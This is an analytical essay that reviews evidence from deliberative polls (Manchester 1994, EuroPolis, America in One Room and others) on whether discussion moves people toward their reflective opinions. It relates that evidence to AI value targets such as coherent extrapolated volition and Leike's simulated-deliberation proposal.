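# Does deliberation move people toward their reflective opinions? Evidence from deliberative polls and what it means for AI simulations

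## What is a reflective opinion, and how can an experiment test for one?

A reflective opinion, or reflective view, is the opinion a person would hold on a question with full information and unlimited time to think. It can differ a good deal from what they tell a pollster today. Most people give politics little attention, so they often answer survey questions about subjects they have never considered, such as pension reform or a new voting system. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "nonattitudes" in 1964. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) thought "minimal attitudes" was usually a more accurate description, but they agreed that the typical respondent has barely considered the question before being asked.

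Political theorists disagree about whether governments should follow the public's present opinions or its reflective opinions, meaning what it would think after study and debate. Researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people want, face a similar question about whether a powerful system should act on the wishes people state or on those they would have if they understood more. Acting on the wishes people would have requires some way for people to reach their reflective opinions, and the obvious candidates are learning and discussion. Since the 1990s, social scientists have studied how learning and discussion affect opinions in random samples of the public. They record people's opinions, give them information and time to argue, and record their opinions again.

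### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this sort for AI is coherent extrapolated volition. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the goal for a superintelligent AI, assuming that engineers had already solved the harder problem of giving such a system any stable goal. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

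A person's reflective opinion is harder to determine when the question is harder. Suppose we want to know how Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, would write the code of a friendly AI. He would first need years of schooling, answers to moral questions he cannot yet frame, and perhaps a better brain. Different possible future Freds would probably write different code, and it is doubtful that today's Fred would recognize any of them as himself.

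Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". Fred's diamond is an example of knowing more. Thinking faster covers the better plan that a person would find with another week's thought. Being closer to the people we would like to be concerns motives that a person disowns. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Growing up together is the part closest to deliberation. People form their views in company, so the AI would have to model how they influence one another instead of extrapolating each person alone "in a padded cell".

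The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled preference of 10 percent of humanity might offset a minor, confused preference of 60 percent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a plainer restatement, sets very demanding conditions. People would have to know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and know themselves perfectly.

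Yudkowsky attached three warnings to any extrapolation of what a person would want, about its distance, spread and muddle. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible. Spread is unpredictability. A person's volition has spread if they might end up wanting any of several things, depending on chance or on facts that nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.

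All three weaken the case for acting, and they do so faster for positive steps than for vetoes. Humanity's distant extrapolated selves could block a catastrophe with less agreement than they would need to order a change that nobody alive understands. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was to stop rather than guess. Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit between human beings, where a friend's disagreement after hearing the argument settles the matter.

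*CEV: Coherence versus Extrapolation* questions whether the parts of the proposal fit together. It argues that people differ more in their distant ideals than in their practical judgments, so agreement gets harder to find the further their views are extrapolated. It suggests finding humanity's common volition first and extrapolating it afterward. *Coherent Extrapolated Dreaming* raises a more basic problem. An AI might work out what a person would say after long contemplation or many good conversations, but without a theory of what makes something capable of becoming wise, which nobody has, it is hard to say which contemplation or conversations to trust. Experiments on deliberation don't supply that theory, but they do show what happens when real people go through one process that sounds promising.

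### Fishkin's counterfactual public

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, arrived at a similar counterfactual in the early 1990s through democratic theory. Philosophers often argue from imagined choices. In John Rawls's "original position", for instance, people choose their society's principles without knowing what place they will have in it, and the philosopher has to work out what they would choose. Fishkin and Luskin object that such arguments need controversial assumptions about the choosers, and that apparently trivial changes to those assumptions can lead to very different principles. They propose running an actual experiment instead. In a deliberative poll, researchers take a random sample of the public, put it in better conditions than those of ordinary political life, and record what the participants think at the end. The result is meant to show what the public "would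 think if they thought, knew, and talked more". Fishkin and Luskin hold that policymakers should therefore give it some weight, and that the public should too, because it is a better cue than an ordinary poll.

A deliberative poll gives a good picture of what the public would think after deliberating only if two conditions hold. First, the deliberation must have caused the change, rather than something in the news that week (internal validity). Second, the participants must resemble the public closely enough that everyone else would have changed in the same way (external validity). Even then, the claim is much more modest than Yudkowsky's, because participants get some weeks' notice and a few days of study and discussion, but no extra intelligence or better character. That probably puts the result somewhere between his short and medium distances.

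According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), many theorists of deliberative democracy expect well-structured discussion to make people's opinions more reflective as well as better informed. Researchers can use a quiz to check whether people are better informed. It is much harder to establish whether their opinions are more reflective, which is what an AI designer would most need to know.

### Leike's proposal to simulate deliberation

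Jan Leike's *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023) separates the problem of fitting an AI to one user's preferences from the problem of deciding what it should do for everybody, such as whether it should refuse to tell a racist joke or how it should answer a question about abortion. Technology companies were mostly settling such matters by themselves. Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wanted to hand them to mini-publics, panels chosen by lot to deliberate on behalf of a wider public. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, and an AI company has millions of questions, so he tried to find a way around the expense.

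In Leike's plan, developers first collect questions that depend on values, such as borderline cases in a chatbot's content policy. They then pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on those questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record everything. Next they train a language model to imitate the participants, giving it a page or two about each person's upbringing, politics and moral convictions. To answer a new question, they run many copies of the model, each with a different background, let the copies debate, and combine their conclusions by compromise or a voting rule. Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that would let a user contest it and immediately start a simulated panel. He meant the simulation to be an inexpensive approximation of human deliberation, and wanted people to keep making the important decisions.

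To test whether the simulation worked, participants could rate how well the model represented them. Comparing the decisions of simulated panels with those of real ones was closest to what Leike cared about, but it was also the most expensive test because it required convening real panels. The model's skill at predicting the recorded words would be weak evidence, since most of that skill concerns phrasing. Researchers have since begun to study such simulations, for example in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026).

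The post's subtitle presents the plan as a step toward Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Both concern what people would think under different conditions, but Leike distinguished between them. Yudkowsky's idea would require the simulated people to keep revising their views as if they were making intellectual and moral progress. Leike wanted to represent the values of people alive now and to repeat the human recordings as those values changed, though this would limit moral progress to a human pace. He also thought that simulating a change of mind was technically hard for the models of 2023, which is a problem because the reason for holding a deliberation is that people may change their minds. Even a simulation that matched a real panel perfectly would inherit the panel's flaws, so it could represent people's reflective views no better than the panel does.

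### The full-consideration attitude

*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) defines a person's reflective opinion as their full-consideration attitude, A*, which is the attitude they would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. The paper stipulates that A* is the attitude most in line with the person's own values and interests, so two people who know all the same facts can still have different A*s. Attitudes to a policy are measured on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly for), with 0.5 as neutral. A is the attitude a person holds at a given moment, A1 is their attitude before deliberation, and A2 is their attitude after it.

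An attitude is more "appropriate", in their terminology, the nearer it lies to A*:

appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

If a woman supports a new tax at 0.8 and her full-consideration attitude (A*) is 0.3, her present attitude has an appropriateness of 0.5. If deliberation lowers her support to 0.6, its appropriateness rises to 0.7. The formula measures only how close her attitude is to A*, not her reasons for holding it. Two people can hold the same attitude even if only one of them has studied the subject, and someone who learns a lot over a weekend without changing her attitude may have been at A* from the start.

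Nobody can carry out that calculation for a real person. Luskin and colleagues say that A* is never known and that even estimating it can be tricky. They use it as a concept to reason with, so they only need to assume that it exists.

Even assuming a single number for each person and issue is substantial, because it leaves no room for Yudkowsky's spread. If the order in which Fred read the arguments, or which neighbors he argued with, would permanently change the view he reached, then unlimited reflection has several possible endpoints and the distance to "the" full-consideration attitude has no definite value. The definition also appeals to a person's own values, which Leike observed tend to shift as people get more education and learn to think more critically. It doesn't specify whether A* should be based on the values a person had before deliberating or the ones she would have after reflection.

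### How a deliberative poll works

In the standard design, as Fishkin and Luskin describe it, researchers first interview a random sample of the population about the issue, as in an ordinary survey. They then invite the respondents to an event, usually a weekend long. Paying participants and covering their travel costs helps bring in people who would not otherwise come. Those who attend still tend to be older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who decline, but Fishkin and Luskin report that the differences are mostly small.

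Before the event, participants receive briefing materials that set out the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue has usually checked these materials for balance and accuracy. In a sense the experiment starts before the event, because people who know they will soon discuss a subject, often on television, read more about it and talk about it with family and friends, most of whom think as they do.

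On site, the organizers randomly assign participants to small groups. Trained moderators encourage quiet participants to speak, keep talkative ones from dominating, and make sure the group considers every major argument, without steering it toward agreement. Each group also writes questions for a panel of experts and policymakers with opposing views, who answer them in front of everyone. Participants alternate between group discussions and panel sessions. At the end, everyone answers the same opinion questions again in private, without a vote or group verdict.

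Many deliberative polls add a control group, a separate random sample that answers the questions without deliberating. Suppose that average support for a proposal rises by 0.06 among the participants and by 0.04 in the control group over the same weeks. Outside events then probably account for most of the participants' rise, and deliberation for about 0.02. Fishkin and Luskin call these groups "(quasi) control groups", a fair qualifier because invited people choose whether to come, so chance alone doesn't determine who deliberates.

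Citizens' assemblies share many features with deliberative polls but have a different purpose. Poole-Dayan (2025), in *From Dialogue to Decision*, describes deliberative assemblies as representative samples of citizens who make collective decisions through facilitated learning and deliberation. An assembly typically meets over several sessions, which allows more learning than a weekend does, and finishes by voting on recommendations. In some cases, such as British Columbia's, these can become the basis of constitutional change. But the need for a joint decision puts pressure on members to converge, and Luskin and colleagues warn that seeking consensus or holding interim shows of hands can produce agreement by itself. A final vote also records only members' final positions, so researchers can't tell how far members moved unless they also surveyed them at the outset.

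### Net and gross change

"How much did opinions change?" has two answers, which can be very different. Suppose ten people rate a plan for a new tram line from 0 to 1, before and after deliberating.

| Person | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
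| 7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 |

Net change is the shift in the group's average. Here it is 0.06, because the three people whose support for the tram fell cancel half of the increase from the four whose support rose. Gross change is the average distance that individuals moved in either direction. The ten distances add up to 1.8, so gross change is 0.18, three times as large. Researchers also report net change as a shift in the share who support a proposal. Four of the ten people were above the midpoint before and six were afterward, so supporters went from a minority to a majority even though the average moved only slightly.

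Both figures can mislead. If five people had risen by 0.2 and five had fallen by 0.2, net change would be zero, which could be mistaken for deliberation having no effect. Gross change can overstate the effect, because people who have hardly thought about a question give somewhat different answers each time they hear it, and these differences count as gross change even if nobody has reconsidered anything. Random differences tend to cancel out in an average, which is why Fishkin and Luskin find net change more impressive. A control group that answers the questions twice shows how much gross change occurs without deliberation.

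### What the evidence can test

Researchers can't observe A* directly, so they can only ask whether the opinion changes they do observe are what they would expect if people were moving toward it. They can start with the size of the changes. Some political scientists think that voters already get close to their informed preferences by following simple cues, a view Fishkin and Luskin call "extenuationist". If that were right, deliberation should change opinions little. Large changes therefore count against this view. Small changes are ambiguous, because participants may have started near their reflective opinions or the weekend may have been too short to move them.

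Random answering doesn't move opinions in a consistent direction, so if the same sort of information moves different samples the same way, something more is at work. The absence of a common direction proves less, because people with different values have different A*s and might sensibly diverge as they learn. The cause of a change also matters, since a person who changes her mind because of an argument is more likely to have moved toward A* than one who gave in to a confident neighbor. Luskin and colleagues looked for signs of such pressure in small groups and found only weak ones. An opinion that fades within weeks of the event may have reflected the group more than the person, although people also forget good reasons.

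The two remaining tests correspond closely to Yudkowsky's warnings. Convening a second panel on the same question is a way of measuring spread: if two random samples of one population, given the same treatment, come to clearly different conclusions, then at least one of them has not arrived at the population's reflective view, supposing there is a single one. Coherence, in the sense of opinions that fit with each other and with the values a person professes, is the opposite of muddle. (Yudkowsky's own "coherent" refers to agreement between people, which is a separate matter.)

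Failing one of these tests can be informative, but passing all of them would not show that opinions had moved toward A*. Suppose someone's answer moves from 0.4 to 0.6. The appropriateness of her attitude rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if her A* is 0.8, but falls from 0.9 to 0.7 if her A* is 0.3. The survey records the same two answers in either case. The other tests can't distinguish these cases either, because people who share an error can pass them. Two panels that read the same subtly slanted briefing could move a long way in the same direction for reasons they could state, agree with each other, keep their new views for years and adjust their other opinions to fit.

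A group's average can also move toward the average of its members' reflective opinions while each member moves away from his own. Suppose two people would hold attitudes of 0.2 and 0.8 after full consideration, but arrive holding 0.3 and 0.6. After talking, both hold 0.5. The group's average has risen from 0.45 to 0.5, which matches the average of their reflective opinions. But the first person's distance from his reflective opinion has grown from 0.1 to 0.3, and the second's from 0.2 to 0.3.

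## How much do opinions change in deliberative polls?

Participants in a deliberative poll typically finish about a fifth of the scale away from where they began. Luskin and colleagues pooled 21 polls from 1994 to 2009, eleven of them in the United States, five in Britain, and the rest in Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union. On a scale from 0 to 1, individual participants moved an average of 0.203 in either direction (gross change), while the group's mean moved an average of 0.092 (net change). The net average ignores the direction of each change, so a rise on one issue does not cancel a fall on another.

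On a question with five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", neighboring answers are 0.25 apart. The average participant therefore moved about four-fifths of that distance, and the average opinion moved a little over a third of it. Luskin and colleagues give an example that comes close to both figures. Out of 100 people, 20 go from neutral to agreeing, 20 go from neutral to agreeing strongly, 24 go from disagreeing to disagreeing strongly, and 36 keep the same answer.

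Net change = (0.20 × 0.25) + (0.20 × 0.50) − (0.24 × 0.25) = 0.09

Gross change = (0.20 × 0.25) + (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.24 × 0.25) = 0.21

The proposal gains 40 supporters in this example, which would be a major political shift. But less dramatic patterns give nearly the same figures. If 58 people move one step toward agreement and 22 move one step away, net change is again 0.09 and gross change is 0.20, yet it's possible that nobody has changed sides and that some supporters and opponents just feel more or less strongly than before.

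The net figure also somewhat overstates net change in whole samples, because Luskin and colleagues calculated it within each small group and then averaged across issues and groups. The groups had about 15 members, few enough for a group's average to shift by chance. If individual changes were independent, roughly bell-shaped and centered on zero, gross change of 0.203 would still shift a typical group's average by 0.203/√15, or about 0.05. These shifts largely cancel out across a sample of several hundred. The net figure of 0.092 is well above 0.05, so chance can't explain all of it.

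### How many attitudes change

Another approach is to count the attitudes that moved. Across nine national polls, Fishkin found significant change on 72 percent of 58 attitude indices, according to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, a review by a British charity that promotes public participation. An index combines answers to questions on one subject, so it is less noisy than a single question and can detect smaller shifts. "Significant" means only that chance would rarely produce a shift that large. With 300 participants, a shift of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale can qualify. Fishkin also measured from first contact to the end of the event, so his count includes changes that happened in the weeks beforehand. Even so, he found about 42 significant changes, while chance alone would produce about three at the usual 5 percent threshold.

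In *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, Han, Fishkin and Luskin reached a similar conclusion from 22 polls. They found that significant net change was "far more rule than exception", although it varied between issues and settings. Votes can move further than policy attitudes. Fishkin and Luskin report that in a poll before Britain's 1997 general election, Labour and the Conservatives each lost about 10 percent of the sample's votes and the Liberal Democrats gained about 20 percent. In Australia in 1999, support for becoming a republic rose by 16 percentage points.

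Deliberative polls do not always change how people intend to vote, although the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes "dramatic, statistically significant changes in views" in every poll. Fishkin and Luskin found no appreciable change in vote intentions when Danes deliberated in 2000 about adopting the euro, and suggested that six earlier referendums on European matters had already informed the public. Involve's figures for the same poll seem to show a larger change, with support rising from 45 to 56 percent and opposition from 37 to 43 percent. Both rose because almost everyone who had been undecided picked a side. Among people who took a side, support rose only from about 55 to 57 percent.

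### Crime in Britain, 1994

The first deliberative poll brought 301 people to Manchester for a weekend in April 1994 to discuss crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* (2002) that interviewers had questioned a random sample of 869 voters, 74 percent of those they approached, and invited them to attend. The offer included £50, a good hotel and a chance to question politicians. Those who came differed significantly from those who stayed away on only 14 of 102 measures, although they knew somewhat more about law and politics. Participants spent about five and a half hours in small groups and five hours questioning experts and members of parliament.

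Before and after deliberating, participants answered 49 questions about policy and three about disputed facts, such as whether prison hardens criminals. The average answer changed significantly on 35 of the 52 questions. The table gives examples, with 5 meaning the strongest agreement.

| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% |
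| Send only dangerous criminals to prison | 3.07 | 3.44 | 62% |
| Keep the right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% |
| Give all murderers a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 | 47% |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 | 51% |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% |

Every significant change on punishment was toward leniency, and nearly all those on defendants' rights favored the defendant. Participants also lost some faith in policing and home security, and put more weight on parenting and school discipline. They seemed to put less weight on unemployment and poverty, though only two questions covered those. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell note that participants were still fairly tough on criminals at the end, though less so than at the start.

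The largest shift on any five-point question, about sending more offenders to prison, was 0.49 points, or 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale. The researchers think a shift of a full point would be almost impossible, because many people start close to where they will end up and others move in opposite directions. When they combined related questions into five indices, net changes ranged from 0.034 to 0.062, or between a fifth and two-fifths of a standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' opinions varied. I would call these moderate changes in the public's mood about crime, though they are spread across many questions.

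The last two rows of the table show how much movement an average can hide. Half the participants changed their answer about making prison life tougher, but the average barely changed. People may sensibly move in opposite directions. After learning that prison often fails to reform people, one person may decide that it should be kinder and another that it should be more frightening. *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll*, a study of energy policy in Idaho, notes that most assessments look only at aggregate change, even though theory suggests that individuals may change in idiosyncratic ways. However, careless answers also produce many individual changes with little effect on the average.

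### Why answers can change when opinions don't

Converse proposed that survey answers are unstable because a small part of the public answers consistently and a much larger part answers more or less at random. Someone who picks twice at random from five answers will give a different answer 80 percent of the time and will move an average of 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. If half a sample did this and the other half never changed their answers, gross change would be 0.20, almost exactly the average across the 21 polls, without anyone having reconsidered anything. Random answering probably explains less of the actual change than this example suggests, since many of the measures in those polls average several questions, but gross change by itself is still weak evidence of deliberation.

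Regression to the mean is a related problem. Suppose everyone's settled opinion is 0.5, but on any given day a random half of them answer 0.75 and the other half answer 0.25. The people who first answered 0.75 will average 0.5 the next time, so a researcher who looked only at them would conclude that supporters had softened by 0.25. Opponents would seem to have softened just as much, while the overall average stayed the same. The risk is greatest for claims about people selected by their first answers, such as those who began with the strongest views. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell faced a version of this problem when they tested whether participants moved toward the rest of their small group, because an unusually high first answer puts a person above the group and also makes a later fall more likely.

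Being surveyed repeatedly can also affect people's answers. A first interview may prompt them to think about the subject, or they may remember what they said and repeat it to seem consistent. When researchers compare everyone they first interviewed with only those who remained, the difference may come from who dropped out. The Manchester figures compare the same participants before and after, which avoids this problem.

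Participants may also change their answers because they understand the question differently. In the model of survey answering that Bradburn (1998) describes, respondents have to understand a question before they generate an answer and fit it to the choices on offer. After a weekend of discussion, "tougher sentences" may mean something more specific to a participant than it did before, so she could give a new answer without having changed her view of how long burglars should spend in prison.

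A control group deals with several of these problems, because news events, random answering and the effects of being interviewed should influence both groups about equally. The same goes for regression to the mean if the groups started with similar opinions. But a control group can't correct for differences in who agrees to attend or who drops out, and it doesn't help if deliberation changes how people understand the questions. The Manchester poll had no control group. In several later polls, organizers telephoned a separate random sample once, at about the time participants completed their final questionnaires. This accounts for outside events, but not for the effects of being interviewed twice.

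### EuroPolis, 2009

EuroPolis had a better comparison. In May 2009, shortly before the European Parliament elections, 348 people from across the European Union met near Brussels for three days to discuss immigration and climate change. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compared them with a control group of 729 people who didn't attend. Both groups answered questions in April and August, and participants also did so when they arrived and when they left.

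The table reports all four attitudes on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column shows the participants' change minus the control group's change.

| Attitude | Participants, April to August | Controls, April to August | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to immigration | 5.47 to 5.79 | 5.08 to 5.10 | 0.30 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 to 5.97 | 5.60 to 5.61 | 0.61 |
| Combat climate change even if it hurts the economy | 5.87 to 6.32 | 5.56 to 5.80 | 0.21 |
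| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 to 8.26 | 7.49 to 7.62 | 0.60 |

Support for climate action rose by 0.45 among participants and by 0.24 over the same months in the control group, who stayed at home, so more than half of the participants' rise probably had some cause other than deliberation. The control group hardly changed on the other three measures. Participants' views of how serious the problems were changed more than their views of what to do about them. Relative to the control group, the two policy attitudes changed by only 0.03 and 0.02, after dividing by ten to match the 0-to-1 scale.

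These differences are for August, and some of the participants' opinions had moved further by the end of the event. Their support for climate action had risen to 6.65 when they left Brussels. More than half of that rise came before they arrived, and nobody interviewed the control group at the end of the event, so it is unknown how much of the rise the event caused.

Participants were already more favorable to immigration than the controls in April, and they were better educated and more interested in politics. Sanders therefore used a statistical model to compare people with similar starting opinions and backgrounds, and estimated the effect of attending at 0.38 for attitudes to immigration and 0.37 for climate action. Weighting the participants to resemble the controls in gender, education and political interest raised the estimates slightly, to 0.41 and 0.44. The climate estimate is roughly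 twice the simple difference, so it depends heavily on the adjustment for the groups' different starting points.

Attending also seems to have affected opinions that were not on the agenda. Participants' sense of being European rose from 7.11 to 7.53, while that of controls rose from 6.76 to 6.83.

Sanders acknowledges that no adjustment can show whether people willing to spend a weekend deliberating are also more willing to change their minds. The organizers invited 600 people, and 252 did not attend. The control group began with 1,300 people and lost 571 before August. If those who dropped out were the people whose opinions were changing, the remaining controls would look more stable than the public was. Participants also answered the questionnaire four times, while controls answered it only twice. I think the evidence for a real effect is good, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

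### The criticism that changes are few and small

Some pollsters criticized deliberative polls from the start, mainly the National Issues Convention, a deliberative poll in Austin, Texas, in January 1996, at which 459 Americans discussed the economy, the family and foreign policy. Daniel Merkle and Warren Mitofsky both objected that the changes in opinion were few and small. Pew Research Center's *Volatility Still to Come in New Hampshire* (1996) made the same objection under the heading "The Big Poll That Didn't". Of 81 questions, 61 showed essentially no change. Opposition to slowing the growth of Medicare spending, for example, went from 56 to 55 percent. On another 13 questions, participants only became more convinced of what they already thought. The balance of opinion shifted on the remaining seven.

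A few of the changes were substantial. The share who named economic pressure, rather than a decline in values, as the biggest problem facing families rose from 35 to 51 percent. The Virginian-Pilot reported that support for a flat tax fell from 43.5 to 29.8 percent. Pew replied that focus groups or ordinary diagnostic polls could have revealed the weak support for a flat tax more efficiently.

Austin may not have been typical. Only a quarter of its questions showed significant change, compared with two-thirds in Manchester, where participants spent the whole weekend on one subject. Fishkin and Luskin say that well over half of the policy questions across their polls have shown significant net change. Most of these tallies come from the people who developed the method, so they call for some caution. In *Fishkin and Luskin Reply to Lupia*, a response to a critic, Fishkin and Luskin name researchers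 at Yale, Copenhagen, Siena and elsewhere who have analyzed some of the data independently, but admit that they have been slow to make the data widely available.

Fishkin also has a more philosophical reply, which Involve quotes. He thinks policymakers should discount opinions people have barely thought about, and that this discount "should be lifted" when an opinion survives serious deliberation unchanged. On this view, the Medicare result was worth having because it showed that opposition persisted after people had heard the other side. That seems right to me, but Pew is still partly right. An ordinary poll would have given policymakers almost exactly the same number, although nobody could have known in advance that the opposition would persist.

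## Do opinions change in a predictable direction?

In the Manchester deliberative poll, every significant change in opinion on punishment was toward leniency. Deliberation may make people more liberal on any topic, or they may just expect less of prisons after learning about them.

Opinion change could be predictable in several ways. Deliberation could push people toward the same political side on issues as different as crime, taxes and foreign policy. It could also make opposed camps converge, in which case the direction of a person's change would depend on where they started. Even if neither happened, someone who knew the issue and a sample's starting opinions might still be able to predict which way the sample would move.

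A consistent shift in one direction across topics would be the hardest finding to reconcile with the idea that deliberation brings people closer to their full-consideration attitudes, because it would suggest that something about the event itself moves people. But it wouldn't be conclusive. If most people know little about foreign countries, for instance, learning about them could make people more internationally minded on many issues without any bias in the event.

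### Political tilt

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, wrote in 2004 that many deliberative democrats are motivated by "a desire to change specific political outcomes", and that he sensed "a power grab by the articulate class". On the left, Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research dismissed a set of budget forums in 2010 as propaganda, after noting that they had a prominent conservative funder.

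*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) quotes both complaints and proposes a way to test them. Surveys can't reveal an organizer's motives, but if a hidden agenda worked, opinions would shift in the same direction in poll after poll. Such a shift might also happen without anyone intending it. Some conservative principles, such as holding people responsible for their own misfortune, are uncomfortable to voice in a mixed group. Talking about the common good could make people more receptive to collective solutions, and treating everyone as equals for a weekend could make them more egalitarian.

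Gastil and his colleagues collected 65 survey statements from deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark, all of them statements on which participants' opinions had changed significantly. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated how liberal or conservative each statement was. The researchers called this scale "Zeitgeist" to keep the coders from relying on their own ideas of liberalism. The coders also rated the statements for cosmopolitanism (favoring cooperation across borders over nationalism), sustainability, egalitarianism (as opposed to hierarchy) and collectivism (as opposed to individualism).

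The researchers then compared these ratings with the change in agreement. A statement that went from 36 to 51 percent agreement scored +15. If deliberation moved people toward liberal views, liberal statements would tend to gain support and conservative ones to lose it, so liberalism would correlate positively with the change in agreement. The correlation was 0.02, which is close to zero. It was 0.21 for cosmopolitanism, 0.17 for egalitarianism, 0.11 for collectivism and −0.13 for sustainability. Even the largest of these is weak, accounting for only about 4 percent of the variation in the change in agreement.

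The evidence for these smaller tilts is thin. Gastil and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they check for a link in only one direction. They also counted results at the 10 percent level as marginally significant. In a two-tailed test, a correlation as large as the one for cosmopolitanism would appear about 9 percent of the time if there were no real link. For collectivism, they report a one-tailed figure of 9 percent, but this looks like a mistake, because a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements gives about 19 percent.

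The finding of no liberal tilt is not very secure either. With 65 statements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.22 to 0.26, so the study is evidence against a large tilt in either direction but not a modest one. The statements also overlap. Eight are about which energy source to pursue first and four are about whether Australia should be a monarchy or a republic, and within each group one option can hardly gain support unless another loses it. The organizers had also published only the questions on which opinion changed significantly, so the sample leaves out every small change, and this omission probably exaggerates any correlations.

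The correlations were much stronger for the 25 statements about how the world works, such as "more free trade means more jobs". Among these, opinion change correlated with cosmopolitanism at 0.43 and with collectivism at 0.53. The correlation with liberalism was 0.32 for these factual statements and −0.26 for the 21 policy recommendations, though neither was significant. The researchers suggest that deliberation may encourage a liberal picture of the world and a conservative approach to policy, in which case the two effects would cancel out in the overall figure. They thought of dividing the statements this way only after presenting their preliminary results, so the pattern is still a hypothesis to test.

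The shifts on factual statements could also have a more innocent explanation than Posner's. If free trade creates more jobs than most people think, participants who learn this will agree more with a cosmopolitan statement because they are better informed, not because someone swayed them. Opinions would then move in one direction because the facts happened to favor one side. But slanted briefing materials would also mostly affect factual beliefs, since much of what they provide is facts. One test would be to ask factual questions with known answers, some inconvenient for the left and some for the right, and see whether deliberation corrects both kinds of error equally. Gastil and his colleagues couldn't do this because the claims they studied were disputed and couldn't simply be marked right or wrong.

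### America in One Room, 2019

A larger experiment, America in One Room, allowed a closer look at the two sides of American politics. In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions over the same period, and their answers hardly changed.

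*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the 26 proposals that most divided the parties. On each, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans had chosen the other. Most people in each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme.

Fishkin and colleagues expected discussion to bring the parties closer together. They argued that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's case, and that people try harder to be accurate when they have to justify themselves and believe their views will matter. There was also good reason to expect discussion to drive the parties further apart. Partisans tend to argue against evidence they dislike and accept evidence they like, so hearing from opponents can harden their views.

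The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 19, the parties either moved significantly closer or ended up on the same side of the scale. That count was 20 after comparison with the control group. The table gives some examples.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of refugees | 3.30 to 2.39 | 7.05 to 4.72 | 3.75 to 2.33 |
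| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 to 8.56 | 4.24 to 6.15 | 2.92 to 2.41 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 to 1.84 | 7.52 to 5.72 | 5.65 to 3.88 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate to 15% | 2.50 to 1.57 | 5.77 to 3.45 | 3.27 to 1.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 to 6.34 | 3.26 to 2.57 | 5.05 to 3.77 |
| Give each newborn a "baby bond" | 6.82 to 3.51 | 2.68 to 1.35 | 4.14 to 2.16 |
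| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 to 7.94 | 3.49 to 2.96 | 4.59 to 4.98 |

Some of these changes were large. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for baby bonds, a government fund that each child could use at 18, fell from 62 to 21 percent.

The parties rarely converged by moving toward each other. Republicans moved at least 0.7 points toward the Democratic side on 15 proposals, and Democrats moved at least that far toward the Republican side on six, but no proposal was in both groups. The gap usually narrowed because only one party moved, or because both moved in the same direction and one moved further. For example, both parties became less supportive of cutting the number of refugees, but Republicans changed much more.

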